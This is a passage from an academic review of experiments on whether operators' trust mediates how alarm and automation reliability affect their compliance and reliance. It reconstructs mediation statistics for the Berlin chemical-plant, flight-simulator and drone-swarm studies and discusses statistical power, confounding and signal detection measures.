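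Subtraction removes anything about a person that adds equally to the scores for both alarms. Operators who rate generously and follow instructions readily would report high trust in both alarms and agree with both often. In a comparison between people, this would make b look larger than it is, but these tendencies cancel out in the differences. Subtraction doesn't remove influences that differ between the two alarms. An attentive operator may notice the worse alarm's errors and, as a result, both rate it lower on trust and stop answering it. Trust and agreement would then change together even if neither caused the other.

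### An alarm that nobody could check

Wiczorek and Manzey's *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* reports a 2010 experiment, run in Berlin on a simulated chemical plant, that applied Baron and Kenny's method. In one task, participants had 15 seconds per order to work out how much of a chemical was missing and order it. In the other, they watched containers of the finished product arrive at a control station at a rate of 7.5 a minute. An alarm system showed a red light for containers it classified as faulty and a green light for those it classified as sound. Participants decided whether to click a "repair" button, and had no other information to check the light against.

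Each of the 56 participants worked with an alarm whose positive predictive value (PPV) was 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 or 0.90. The alarm's hit and false-alarm rates were the same in every group and matched those in the earlier worked example. Only the share of faulty containers differed, from about 5% to about 80%, so any effect of PPV could also be an effect of how common faults were. Someone who had learned that most containers were faulty had reason to click "repair" without considering the alarm.

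Participants had to divide their time between the two tasks. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order, gained 2 points for each correct decision about a container, and lost 2 for each wrong one. The points determined a bonus of up to €8 on top of a base payment of €7.

The session ran in this order:

1. Participants practised on 100 containers, and a sound told them whenever their decision was wrong.
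2. They filled in a two-by-two grid with the numbers of correct and wrong red and green lights they thought they had seen. Wiczorek and Manzey calculated each person's perceived PPV from it. Participants also rated their trust.
3. They did both tasks together for 13 minutes without feedback on individual decisions.
4. They saw their overall performance and rated their trust again.
5. They did both tasks for another 13 minutes.

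Participants rated their trust by marking a 20-centimetre line that ran from barely trusting the system to trusting it very strongly. They rated the whole system, its alarms and its silences separately. The analysis used the alarm ratings from step 4 and the responses to red lights from step 5, so the trust ratings came before the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

Wiczorek and Manzey compared different people at each level of the alarm's PPV, although they describe PPV as a within-subjects factor, which would mean that everyone used all five alarms. They also say that they assigned people at random to one of five conditions, in groups of ten to twelve, and their tests have 51 degrees of freedom for error, which is 56 people minus five groups. A within-subjects design with 56 people would have 220. Because each person used only one alarm, stable differences between people in how they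 rate or respond cannot be subtracted out.

### Response rose while trust fell

Participants responded to a larger share of red lights as the alarm's PPV rose. The share jumped between PPVs of 0.50 and 0.70 and exceeded 90% for the two alarms with the highest PPVs. Perceived PPV rose almost linearly with actual PPV, although participants overestimated the PPV at 0.10 and underestimated it at 0.70 and 0.90.

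Trust followed a rough U shape. It was lowest for the alarm with a PPV of 0.50, somewhat higher for the two worse alarms, and much higher for the two better ones. As PPV rose from 0.10 to 0.50, people trusted the alarm less but responded to it more, so greater trust of the kind they rated can't explain why the third group responded more than the first. Trust could have carried the effect only in the upper half of the range, where trust and responses rose together.

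Wiczorek and Manzey think the ratings mostly expressed how predictable the alarms were. An alarm that is wrong nine times in ten is predictable enough that people know what to do when it goes off, but one that is right half the time is not. They argue that participants couldn't learn how the alarm worked because they couldn't compare it with raw data, so the process basis of trust was missing. They suggest that participants instead chose the behaviour they expected to bring the best result. The experiment had no group that could check the alarm, so it doesn't show whether trust would have played a larger role if checking had been possible.

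The U shape also complicates the statistics. The five groups account for about 62% of the variation in response rates, 59% in perceived PPV and 21% in trust, as calculated from the published F ratios. Perceived PPV alone accounts for only 9% of the variation in trust. Some of the gap between 21% and 9% arises because five group averages can fit chance differences more closely than one straight line can. Much of it probably reflects the U shape, because in a linear mediation analysis the rise in trust at one end and its fall at the other largely cancel out.

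If people did rate predictability, b may also have differed between groups. People who reported more "trust" would answer the alarm less if they were sure it was usually wrong, and more if they were sure it was usually right. Pooling the two groups would pull b towards zero. Wiczorek and Manzey don't report testing whether b differed between groups.

### Rebuilding the test from three correlations

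For their mediation analysis, Wiczorek and Manzey took perceived PPV as X, trust as M and the response rate as Y. They found no mediation by trust. They also published the correlations among the three variables across all 56 people, which are enough to reconstruct the regressions approximately:

- perceived PPV and response rate: 0.65
- perceived PPV and trust: 0.30
- trust and response rate: 0.35

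With every variable in standard deviations, c is simply 0.65 and a is 0.30. The other two coefficients are

b = (0.35 − 0.65 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.155 / 0.91 ≈ 0.17

c′ = (0.65 − 0.35 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.545 / 0.91 ≈ 0.60

The figures below are a reconstruction, not the paper's own coefficients.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect, c | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Perceived PPV to trust, a | 0.30 | 0.13 |
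| Trust to response, b | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Direct effect, c′ | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Indirect effect, ab | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The indirect effect is 0.051, or about 8% of the total effect. The analysis passes the first two steps of Baron and Kenny's procedure but fails the third, because b is only about 1.6 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.12).

A failed step is weak evidence that trust carries none of the effect. Sobel's formula gives a 95% interval for ab from about −0.03 to 0.13, so trust might carry none of the effect or as much as a fifth of it. The upper limit may be slightly too low, for the reason given earlier, and a bootstrapped interval would require the original data. Still, a fifth is much less than one would expect if trust were the main mediator. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, the experiment is better evidence that trust does not play a large role than that it plays none.

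### What noise in the ratings could hide

One of those assumptions is that the trust rating contains no measurement error. A mark on a line almost certainly contains some, since the same person might mark a different place five minutes later. Researchers express the consistency of such ratings as a measurement reliability between 0 and 1, which is separate from how often an alarm is right. Error in the mediator, here the trust rating, weakens its measured relation to the other variables, so the analysis attributes some of the indirect effect to the direct path.

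Suppose the trust rating had a measurement reliability of 0.70. Dividing its two correlations by √0.70 raises them to about 0.36 and 0.42. The same equations then give a b of 0.21 and an indirect effect of 0.076, or about 12% of the total effect. These figures are again reconstructed, and 0.70 is assumed because the measurement reliability of a rating made once is unknown.

The rating's measurement reliability would have to be about 0.23 for trust to carry half of the effect, and about 0.16 for trust to carry all of it. A rating that unreliable would be mostly noise. Measurement noise could therefore make a true share of 12%, or even 17% at a measurement reliability of 0.50, look like 8%, but it's unlikely to have hidden a dominant role for trust.

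The participants' estimates of the PPV will have contained errors too, since few people can accurately recall a hundred lights. These errors have the opposite effect, making trust look more important than it is. If the estimates had a measurement reliability of 0.80 and the trust ratings were perfect, correcting for the errors would lower trust's share from 8% to about 6%.

### How many people the test needs

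An experiment can also miss an indirect effect because it has too few participants. *Required Sample Size to Detect the Mediated Effect* (Fritz and MacKinnon, 2007) shows that the number needed depends on the size of each path and on which test the researcher uses, and it gives that number for six common tests.

Fossum and Montoya, in *Replication Report*, repeated these simulations and mostly obtained the same results. They report that the original used standardised paths from 0.14 (small) to 0.59 (large) and aimed for an 80% chance of detecting the indirect effect. When both paths are small and there is no direct effect, Baron and Kenny's procedure needs 20,886 people, because it requires a significant total effect, which is then only 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.02. By standard power formulas, a little over 500 people are enough to test a and b directly. When all the paths, including the direct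 one, are medium (0.39), Baron and Kenny's procedure needs only 75 people.

The Berlin experiment, with 56 people and reconstructed paths of 0.30 and 0.17, lies somewhere between these cases. *Coaching as a growth- or security-oriented process*, which used Fritz and MacKinnon's table to plan its sample, reports that a bootstrapped test needs 162 people for two paths of 0.26. If the true paths matched the reconstructed ones, an experiment with 56 people would find both significant only about one time in five, and would need roughly three times as many people for an 80% chance. The Berlin experiment could hardly have distinguished a trust share of 8% from zero.

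### Timing and third variables

For trust to be the mediator, it has to change before the response does. Researchers call this requirement temporal precedence. An experimenter who collects trust ratings only at the end of a session can't tell whether trust led people to answer the alarm or answering it affected their trust. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, for example, following wrong advice affected people's trust.

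Wiczorek and Manzey measured trust before the second block of responses, which avoids the crudest form of this problem, but by then each participant had already judged nearly 100 containers in the first 13-minute block. Someone who had formed a habit of clicking "repair" on red lights might have come to trust the lights through that habit and then kept responding the same way. In that case, trust would have been measured before the second block of responses without having caused them. A stronger design would measure both variables repeatedly and test whether trust at one point predicts later responses among people who had responded alike until then.

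Temporal precedence does not rule out confounding, in which a third variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. An experimenter who assigns alarms at random can attribute any systematic difference between the groups in trust or in responses to the assignment. But path b depends entirely on comparing people who trust the same alarm to different degrees, and because the experimenter doesn't assign trust, those people may also differ in other ways.

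In the Berlin experiment, one possible common cause of trust and behavior is the overall performance score that participants saw when they rated their trust. A good score could have made them think well of the alarm and also persuaded them to keep their current strategy, which for many meant answering red lights. Some people are also inclined to go along with machines, and might both trust and obey them more.

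A third variable that correlated about 0.39 with both trust and response, and not at all with perceived PPV, would be enough to produce the observed b of 0.17 even if trust had no influence. Confounding can also hide an effect. For example, cautious people might distrust the alarm but still repair every suspect container to be safe. If a third variable of the same strength lowered trust and raised responses, the true b would be 0.34 and trust's share would be 16%.

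The usual remedy is to measure likely third variables and add them to the equations, but this helps only with variables the researcher thought of and measured well. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a better remedy, double randomisation, in which one experiment randomly assigns the cause and a second randomly assigns the mediator. Their example is a 1974 study of self-fulfilling prophecies about race. In the first experiment, white interviewers gave Black applicants shorter and less friendly interviews than white applicants. In the second, interviewers gave some applicants the shorter, less friendly kind of interview and others the longer, friendlier kind, regardless of race. Applicants given the shorter, less friendly interviews performed worse and were more nervous.

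An equivalent for alarms would have to raise some operators' trust without changing the alarm's record or their beliefs about that record. This is difficult. For example, telling operators that a respected company built the alarm might raise their trust, but it would probably also raise their estimate of how often the alarm is right.

Wiczorek and Manzey's analysis has a further weakness, because its X is each person's own estimate of the alarm's PPV, which was not randomly assigned, rather than the alarm that person received. Much of the 0.65 correlation between estimates and responses comes from differences between the five groups, and could arise if the alarm, or the frequency of faults, affected estimates and responses separately. The F ratios imply that the correlation among people who had the same alarm was only about 0.12 if the groups' average estimates and average responses correlated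 perfectly, and about 0.27 if those averages correlated at 0.90. People with the same alarm who disagreed about its PPV therefore seem to have responded fairly similarly, which is a problem for any account in which the response depends on a conscious estimate.

### Whether perceived reliability is already trust

Holding perceived PPV constant makes sense if it is distinct from trust, as in Lee and See's framework. The analysis then tests whether people who hold the same belief about an alarm's PPV, but feel differently about relying on the alarm, respond differently.

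But an operator's trust in an alarm's performance is hard to separate from a belief about how often the alarm is right. If that belief is part of trust, holding it constant removes part of the trust whose effect the researcher wants to measure. This leaves trust based on process and purpose, general goodwill towards the machine, and noise. The researcher might then find that "trust" has no effect because they have already attributed its effect to perceived reliability.

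Close overlap also makes the estimates imprecise. If trust and perceived PPV had correlated at 0.90 in the Berlin experiment, the standard error of b would have been about 0.24 instead of 0.11. Hardly any participants would have been high on one and low on the other, so 56 people would have been far too few to separate the effects of the two.

The actual correlation was only 0.30, so this rating had little in common with perceived PPV. Trust accounts for about 12% of the variation in response rates on its own, and about 3% once perceived PPV is held constant. The analysis can't show which variable is responsible for the remaining 9 points. Even if all of them were due to trust, it would explain much less than the 42% that perceived PPV explains on its own.

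The definition of trust matters much more than those 9 points. Someone who regards the operator's estimate of the PPV as trust in the alarm's performance could take the correlation of 0.65 as evidence that trust guides responses. Wiczorek and Manzey treat the same correlation as evidence of rational consideration. To decide between these interpretations, a researcher would need to use the assigned alarm as the cause, measure both the estimate and trust in performance, and find people whose trust doesn't match their estimate, such as operators who know that an alarm is usually right but are still unwilling to depend on it.

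## Experiments for and against trust as the mediator

In *A Reexamination of the Mediating Effect of Trust*, published a year before Wiczorek and Manzey's study, Bustamante (2009) tested whether an alarm's characteristics influence compliance and reliance through trust. He used structural equation models, which estimate several regressions at once and can treat a set of ratings as imperfect indicators of one underlying attitude. According to Wiczorek and Manzey, who also found little mediation by trust, he found little evidence for the effect.

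A model that combines several ratings in this way can separate the attitude from the noise in each rating, so noise is a less plausible explanation for a null result than it is in the Berlin experiment, where each person marked a single line. Such a model does not correct for a small sample or an unmeasured common cause.

Wiczorek and Manzey cite two studies that seemed to find the opposite, Madhavan and colleagues (2006) and Lees and Lee (2007), as evidence of a close relationship between trust in alarms and responses to them. But trust and responses can be closely related without any mediation. If an alarm's quality correlates at 0.6 with trust and at 0.6 with responses, and nothing else connects trust and responses, they will correlate at 0.36 even though path b, the effect of trust with the alarm held constant, is zero.

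Wiczorek and Manzey take Bustamante's result to suggest that operators act mainly on rational considerations. But their argument rules out only trust. Operators whose trust doesn't affect what they do might be calculating the odds, following a habit, or responding whenever the main task leaves them time.

By 2013, according to Chancey and colleagues, several recent studies that took account of whether trust came before the response had failed to confirm that trust mediates between a system's characteristics and people's responses. These results raised the suspicion that the supporting evidence came mostly from ratings people gave after they had responded. The flight-simulator experiment addressed that suspicion.

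### Forty-four people in a flight simulator

Chancey and colleagues had each of the 44 participants use two alarms, one that was right 90% of the time and one that was right 60% of the time. This let them compare reliability within participants, while they compared error bias between participants. They measured trust halfway through the session so that the ratings could come before the responses they were meant to explain.

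With two causes and two responses, there were four possible indirect effects.

| Cause | Agreement rate | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (90% or 60%) | Partial mediation by trust | No mediation |
| Error bias (false alarms or misses) | No mediation | No mediation |

The three null results do not seem to come from a failed manipulation, since participants evidently noticed the alarms' errors and reacted to them. Reliability and error bias generally affected responses and trust as Chancey and colleagues had predicted, and much as in other studies.

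The single positive result is some evidence that trust can matter. It is weaker evidence that trust is the main mediator, because "partial" mediation can mean any share of the effect between none and all. Chancey and colleagues themselves conclude that other mediators may predict responses better, and they urge caution about strong assumptions that trust is the main one.

Trust plausibly influences whether people agree with an alarm more than how quickly they respond, because agreement is a choice, while reaction time also depends on where the person was looking and whether they were in the middle of a turn. But a significant result for agreement and a non-significant one for reaction time do not establish that the two effects differ. With 44 people, an indirect effect on reaction time could be nearly as large as the one on agreement and still not reach significance. Showing a difference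 would require comparing the two indirect effects directly.

The tests of error bias had much less power. If the groups were equal in size, each had 22 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.86 standard deviations. The agreement rate may also be a poor measure of the effects of error bias. Operators can respond to false alarms by ignoring signals and to misses by acting when there is no signal. Both responses reduce agreement with the alarm, so two groups could behave quite differently but have similar agreement rates. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* later analysed the two kinds of response separately.

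### Agreement without dependence

Agreement rates have another weakness that bears on the positive result, which is that they can differ between alarms even when the operator ignores both. By the matching formula given earlier, an operator who judges every case alone and is right 80% of the time will agree with the 90% alarm on 74% of occasions and with the 60% alarm on 56%, a difference of 18 points.

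On its own, this would inflate the direct effect and leave the indirect effect unchanged. But operators differ in skill. If an operator is right 95% of the time, their agreement with the alarm will fall 27 points, from 86% to 59%. More skilled operators also catch more of the alarm's errors, so they have more reason to lower their trust in the worse alarm. Trust and agreement then change most in the same people, and the analysis will show mediation even if trust had no effect on agreement.

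How much of the flight-simulator result this could explain depends on how well participants could judge the secondary task themselves. It could not have happened in the Berlin experiment, because participants had nothing to check the lights against. Experimenters can guard against it by scoring responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

### Thirty-two people and a drone swarm

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, scored trust and operators' responses separately. They describe the earlier experiments as contradictory and set out to test again whether trust carries the effect of reliability on responses. Their 32 participants supervised a swarm of drones that searched for targets to collect. For each potential target, the swarm used its sensor data to recommend collecting it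 or leaving it, and the participant accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers varied the reliability of the recommendations and compared each person's trust and responses across reliability levels.

Hussein and colleagues found that trust significantly mediated the effect of reliability on the reliance rate, which this report treats as a measure of dependence. Reliability had no significant effect on response time. When the swarm was more reliable, people accepted more of its correct recommendations but rejected fewer of its wrong ones.

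The last finding makes this experiment more persuasive than one that reports only agreement. Someone who ignored the swarm and judged each target alone would accept the same share of correct recommendations, and reject the same share of wrong ones, however often the swarm was right. In the experiment, people accepted a larger share of the correct recommendations and rejected a smaller share of the wrong ones when the swarm was more reliable, so their dependence on it rose with its reliability.

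This doesn't show that they became better at telling good recommendations from bad, because people who become more willing to accept recommendations will accept more of both kinds. In signal detection theory, the ability to tell the two apart is measured by d′, the distance between good and bad recommendations in standard deviations. The numbers below are invented, and d′ is 0.84 in both columns.

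| Per 100 recommendations | Swarm right 60% of the time | Swarm right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct recommendations accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Share of wrong recommendations rejected | 50% | 33% |
| Recommendations accepted | 68 | 88 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 7 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 84 |

In this example, the person was right to defer more to the better swarm, even though the lower share of correct rejections may look like complacency. Had they kept accepting 80% of the correct recommendations and rejecting 50% of the wrong ones, they would have made 77 correct decisions out of 100 instead of 84. Accepting every recommendation would have given 90. But a higher dependence rate is not good or bad in itself, because the extra deference could do more harm than good if collecting the wrong target is much worse than leaving the right one.

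Hussein and colleagues conclude that trust is not just a by-product of the interaction, because it can predict how much people will depend on the swarm. But a by-product could also predict dependence, so this evidence supports their conclusion less strongly than they suggest.

The same three researchers reported a related experiment, also with 32 participants, in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (2020). They varied the swarm's transparency as well as its reliability. Reliability-based and transparency-based trust were both associated with more dependence and shorter response times. But people with more reliability-based trust rejected fewer wrong recommendations, while people with more transparency-based trust rejected more.

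This is a problem for any analysis that uses a single trust score. One supervisor may trust the swarm because it has usually been right, and another because its workings are visible. They can report the same trust and still treat its next mistake differently. From the scores alone, one could predict roughly how often each supervisor would defer, but not which of them would catch the error.

Reliability had no significant overall effect on response times, but if higher trust goes with quicker responses, reliability might still shorten them through trust. Something else, such as a habit of looking more closely at recommendations that are rarely wrong, could lengthen them by a similar amount. The total effect might also have been too small to detect with 32 people.

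### What could explain the split

The Berlin, flight-simulator and swarm experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Berlin plant | Flight simulator | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 44 | 32 |
| System's output | Red or green light | Alarm on a secondary task | Recommendation about a target |
| Cause in the analysis | Each person's estimate of the PPV | Reliability set by the experimenters | Reliability set by the experimenters |
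| Comparison | Between people | Within each person | Within each person |
| Response | Share of red lights answered | Agreement rate | Dependence rate |
| Mediation by trust | None found | Partial | Significant |

The most important difference between the experiments may be which variable the analysis treats as the cause. In the Berlin experiment, path b compares people who gave the same estimate of the alarm's PPV but trusted it to different degrees. In the other two, it compares people who experienced the same change in actual reliability but may have differed in their estimates of it, so an effect of those estimates could be mistaken for an effect of trust. In the reconstructed Berlin figures, the relation between trust and responses falls from 0.35 to 0.17 once the estimate is held constant. The three results could therefore all be correct if trust ratings carry part of reliability's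 effect mainly because they reflect what people believe about reliability.

Within-person comparisons also have more statistical power, partly because a person who has used both a good system and a bad one can rate one against the other. Even if the Berlin experiment had been certain to detect the alarm's effect on trust, its chance of finding the reconstructed indirect effect would have risen only from about one in five to about one in three, so a null result would still have been more likely than not.

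Chance alone would often make the three experiments disagree. If the partial correlation between trust and responses were 0.3 in all three settings, and each experiment were sure to detect the system's effect on trust, standard formulas imply that experiments with samples of 56, 44 and 32 would detect mediation about 61%, 50% and 37% of the time. All three would give the same result only about one time in four. But the split that occurred, with the null result in the largest sample, is among the least likely, at about 7%. Sampling error probably contributed to the disagreement, but differences in design may well have mattered too.

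Small samples also exaggerate the effects they find. With 32 people and one pair of scores from each, the partial correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant. If the true value were 0.2, any experiment of that size that found mediation would have overestimated the correlation. The swarm result is therefore better evidence that trust carries some of the effect than of how much it carries.

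Wiczorek and Manzey attributed their null result to participants being unable to check the alarm. The related swarm experiment counts somewhat against this explanation. If trust guided responses only when people could see into the system, trust based on reliability alone should have had little relation to dependence, but it was associated with high dependence. However, this association does not test whether trust mediates the effect of reliability.

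They also name their single rating of trust as a limitation, since it cannot show whether performance, process and purpose have different effects. The timing of the rating is a less promising explanation for the conflicting results, because the Berlin and flight-simulator experiments both measured trust before the responses they analysed and still had different results.

*The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* tested the role of risk directly by assigning people to high or low risk. It found mediation only in the high-risk groups, so differences in risk could explain why trust mattered in one laboratory and not in another. None of these alarm and swarm experiments similarly tested whether it matters if researchers compare people with themselves, use perceived reliability or give people the opportunity to check.

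### Recent experiments that record behaviour

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved from alarms to AI advisors, and experiments that record what people do have not shown a clear role for trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a conversational AI system's messages were and how closely they were tailored to the user's context. Participants recorded a decision to approve or reject before and after the conversation. Depending on the condition, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection.

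The analysis tested several dimensions of trust as parallel mediators. Only trust in the system's competence predicted the final decision (β = 0.209, p = 0.040), after controlling for the participant's initial position. Initial position was a much stronger predictor (β = 0.479). Neither warmth nor contextualisation had a significant indirect effect. There was therefore some evidence for b, the path from trust to the decision, but not for the indirect effect ab. A p value of 0.040 is also modest evidence when an analysis tests several dimensions.

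This experiment changed the system's manner but not its accuracy, so it does not replicate the alarm studies. Because a warmer manner gives people little reason to change their opinion of a system's competence, trust in competence was unlikely to mediate an effect. The result still shows that trust can help predict decisions without mediating the effect of the feature a designer changed.

Strong correlations between trust and behaviour are easier to find. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 42 people could follow an automated aid's advice while making manoeuvres, and the researchers judged safety by the distance by which participants avoided a collision. Trust ratings correlated with compliance at 0.59 in a group that saw the aid's confidence and at 0.67 in a control group, both well above the 0.35 in Berlin. Participants who complied more also made safer manoeuvres, so they may have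 seen the aid work and trusted it more as a result. Comparing the groups doesn't help to show whether trust increased compliance or the reverse, because showing the aid's confidence did not significantly change average trust.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) has people rate their trust in an AI assistant at the end of one problem, then records whether they switch to its answer on the next problem when it disagrees with their own. The rating always comes before the response, but the previous problem can still influence both, so researchers would need to compare people who had seen the same successes and failures from the assistant.

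*Adjust for Trust* cites earlier work in which people's propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI assistance. If trust influences behaviour, it is therefore more likely to be the trust a person has built up in a particular system than a general disposition, which is one reason to measure trust repeatedly.

Mediators other than trust can also transmit the effect of reliability. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) had people inflate virtual balloons with automation at three levels of reliability. Each pump brought the balloon closer to bursting, so the study measured risk-taking by the number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst. The proposed mediator was the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of what happens. The indirect effect through the sense of agency was 0.55 pumps (95% interval 0.42 to 0.70) and the direct effect was 2.14, so the sense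 of agency accounted for about a fifth of the total effect.

The interval is probably too narrow because the mediation analysis treated every unexploded balloon as an independent observation. The degrees of freedom for the sense-of-agency ratings imply only 51 participants, and trials from the same person resemble each other. The experiment also measured risk-taking, which is different from following an alarm. Even so, it illustrates that an analysis with trust as its only mediator counts the effect of any other mediator as part of the direct effect, or as part of trust's effect if the two mediators are correlated.

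### Surveys of intended use

Surveys find mediation by trust much more readily than experiments do. In *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 345 university-educated adults who had used such systems. Their perceptions of a system's reliability and responsiveness, and their expectations about effort and performance, predicted what Rehman calls affective trust, which in turn strongly predicted their intention to rely on the system. Rehman concludes that evaluations of performance and usability affect reliance through trust.

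However, the survey measured intention, which in Lee and See's framework is the step before behaviour. It therefore leaves out the step from intention to behaviour, where the flight-simulator experiment found trust's influence to be uneven. Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, measured both, treating people's intentions to rely on a robotic swarm and their reliance behaviour as separate outcomes.

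Surveys also measure the cause, the mediator and the outcome by asking the same person, often in one sitting and on similar scales. Some people give favourable answers to everything. If this habit alone made perceived accuracy, trust and intention correlate with each other at 0.3, the mediation equations would give a b of 0.23 and an indirect effect of 0.07, almost a quarter of the total effect. With 345 people, the indirect effect would be about three and a half times its standard error. A survey could show highly significant mediation even if none of the three variables affected the others.

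*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), another recent survey, also measured intended rather than actual reliance, in this case on financial advice from AI systems. People's general trust in AI predicted their intention to rely on the advice (β = 0.227), but hardly did so after controlling for how they evaluated the advice itself (β = 0.053). This is consistent with general attitudes affecting intentions through judgements about the specific case. Trust in the advice was slightly more closely related to intended reliance among people with greater financial literacy.

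*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) examined the use of language models for emotional support, with "Actual System Use" as the outcome and trust and perceived benefits as the mediators. The standardised indirect effects on use were 0.239 for personalisation, 0.235 for privacy, 0.178 for humanlikeness and −0.180 for perceived bias. Each figure combines the two mediators, so trust might account for most of the effect or very little of it. Use also differs from a response to a particular output, since a person may consult a system every evening and disregard much of what it recommends.

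Some writers settle the question by definition. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, describes reliance behaviour as resulting from the attitude of trust. If that definition is taken literally, a driver who leaves the automation on because of tiredness is not relying on it, and no experiment could find reliance that wasn't caused by trust. The alarm and swarm experiments avoid this problem by counting responses regardless of their cause.

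## False alarms, misses and the role of risk

In the flight simulator, Chancey and colleagues found no sign that trust carried the effect of error bias, but their agreement rates combined compliance with reliance. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) made the theoretical case for separating the two by analysing how a rational operator would respond to a warning system.

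### Two responses and two probabilities

An operator who hears a signal needs to know only its positive predictive value (PPV), since how often the alarm's silences are right has no bearing on whether to answer. During silence, only the negative predictive value (NPV) matters. Suppose that leaving a real event unattended costs L and a needless response costs K. Answering a signal is worthwhile when PPV × L is greater than (1 − PPV) × K, which simplifies to

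PPV > K / (K + L)

By the same reasoning, staying with the main task during silence is worthwhile when

NPV > L / (K + L)

The condition for responding to a signal doesn't contain the NPV, and the condition for relying on silence doesn't contain the PPV, so compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. If a missed event is four times as harmful as a needless response, operators should respond to any signal with a PPV above 0.20 but rely on silence only if the NPV is above 0.80.

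Researchers added to this analysis the psychological proposal that each response reflects its own kind of trust. False alarms would lower trust in signals, misses would lower trust in silences, and an operator could trust one a lot and the other very little. The rival view is that operators have a single opinion of the alarm, so any error lowers that opinion and thereby weakens both responses.

Simply adding false alarms to a system isn't a fair test of these views, because false alarms can change the NPV too. If events occur on half of all occasions and an alarm catches 80% of them, raising its false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.40 lowers the NPV from 0.82 to 0.75. Silence is then less informative, so a rational operator might rely on it less. An effect of false alarms on reliance counts against the rational account only if the NPV stayed the same.

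### False alarms that disturb the silence

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article the next year, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) kept the negative predictive value (NPV) constant by using an alert that never missed. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key if the gauge left its permitted range, which it did on half of the 80 trials.

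One group had no aid, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. The remaining two groups had alerts that were right 60% of the time, one with 32 false alarms and no misses, the other with 32 misses and no false alarms. Participants knew which kind of error to expect, so those with the false-alarm-prone alert had no reason to look at the gauge until the alert sounded, and could have focused entirely on tracking while the alert was silent.

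| | Perfect alert | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any alert or failure | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Response time after a true alert (seconds) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Agreement with true alerts | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct silences | 93% | 92% | 82% |

(The text of the technical report gives 98 for the group without an aid and 131 for the perfect alert, but also says that the perfect alert improved tracking, so the table assumes that the two figures are swapped.)

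Misses had no visible effect on compliance, since people answered the miss-prone alert as quickly as the perfect one when it sounded. False alarms slowed responses to true alerts about fourfold. They also made tracking worse while the alert was silent, which Dixon and colleagues take as a sign of reduced reliance. People with the false-alarm-prone alert detected failures less well than people with no alert.

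*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) had reported a similar pattern in eye movements. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention towards the raw data and away from their other tasks, although that study had little statistical power.

People who tracked poorly while the alert was silent may still have trusted the silence. They may have read the gauge in advance because they expected to have to check the next alert and wanted to decide faster when it sounded. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the false-alarm group was slower to respond, but the group might have been even slower without checking the gauge in advance. The agreement rates also suggest that people kept believing the silences, since they agreed with correct ones 92% of the time, almost exactly as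 often as people with a perfect alert.

Dixon and colleagues caution that their result does not rule out a single underlying process. Suppose operators have one level of trust, which false alarms lower by 20 points and misses lower by 10. If reliance drops after trust falls by 5 points, and compliance drops only after it falls by 15, then false alarms will reduce both reliance and compliance, while misses will reduce only reliance.

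Their agreement rates are harder to explain this way. If false alarms lowered a single level of trust more than misses did, the false-alarm group should have agreed less with both alerts and silences. Instead, it agreed with a smaller share of true alerts than the miss-prone group but a larger share of correct silences. The second difference is uncertain because it narrowly misses significance on a two-tailed test and each person in the false-alarm group had only eight correct silences. If it is real, one level of trust can't account for both responses. Two accurate beliefs, one about alerts and one about silences, could account for them, and participants had been told what to expect.

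### Changing one probability at a time

Every alert in that experiment had a perfect PPV, a perfect NPV or both, and people may treat a cue that is never wrong as a special case. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) avoided perfect values in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Their 60 students saw blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether the digit 3, the "threat", was present. Half the grids contained it. In some blocks of trials, a cue appeared before each grid, red to indicate a threat or green to indicate none. Participants gained 10 points for a correct decision, lost 10 for a wrong one, and learned the outcome every time.

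Each person worked with one of four cueing systems. The numbers of errors below follow from the predictive values and the 50% base rate.

| PPV | NPV | False alarms per 100 trials | Misses per 100 trials | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 15 | 4 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 2 | 5 | 92% |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 4 | 15 | 81% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 92% |

Wiczorek and colleagues measured how each cue changed a person's threshold, the amount of evidence the person needed before calling a grid a threat. Signal detection theory calculates it from the share of real threats that the person identifies (H) and the share of harmless grids that the person wrongly calls threats (F):

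c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, and a lower c means greater readiness to report a threat. Blocks without cues supplied a baseline, so that

compliance = c without a cue − c after a red cue

reliance = c after a green cue − c without a cue

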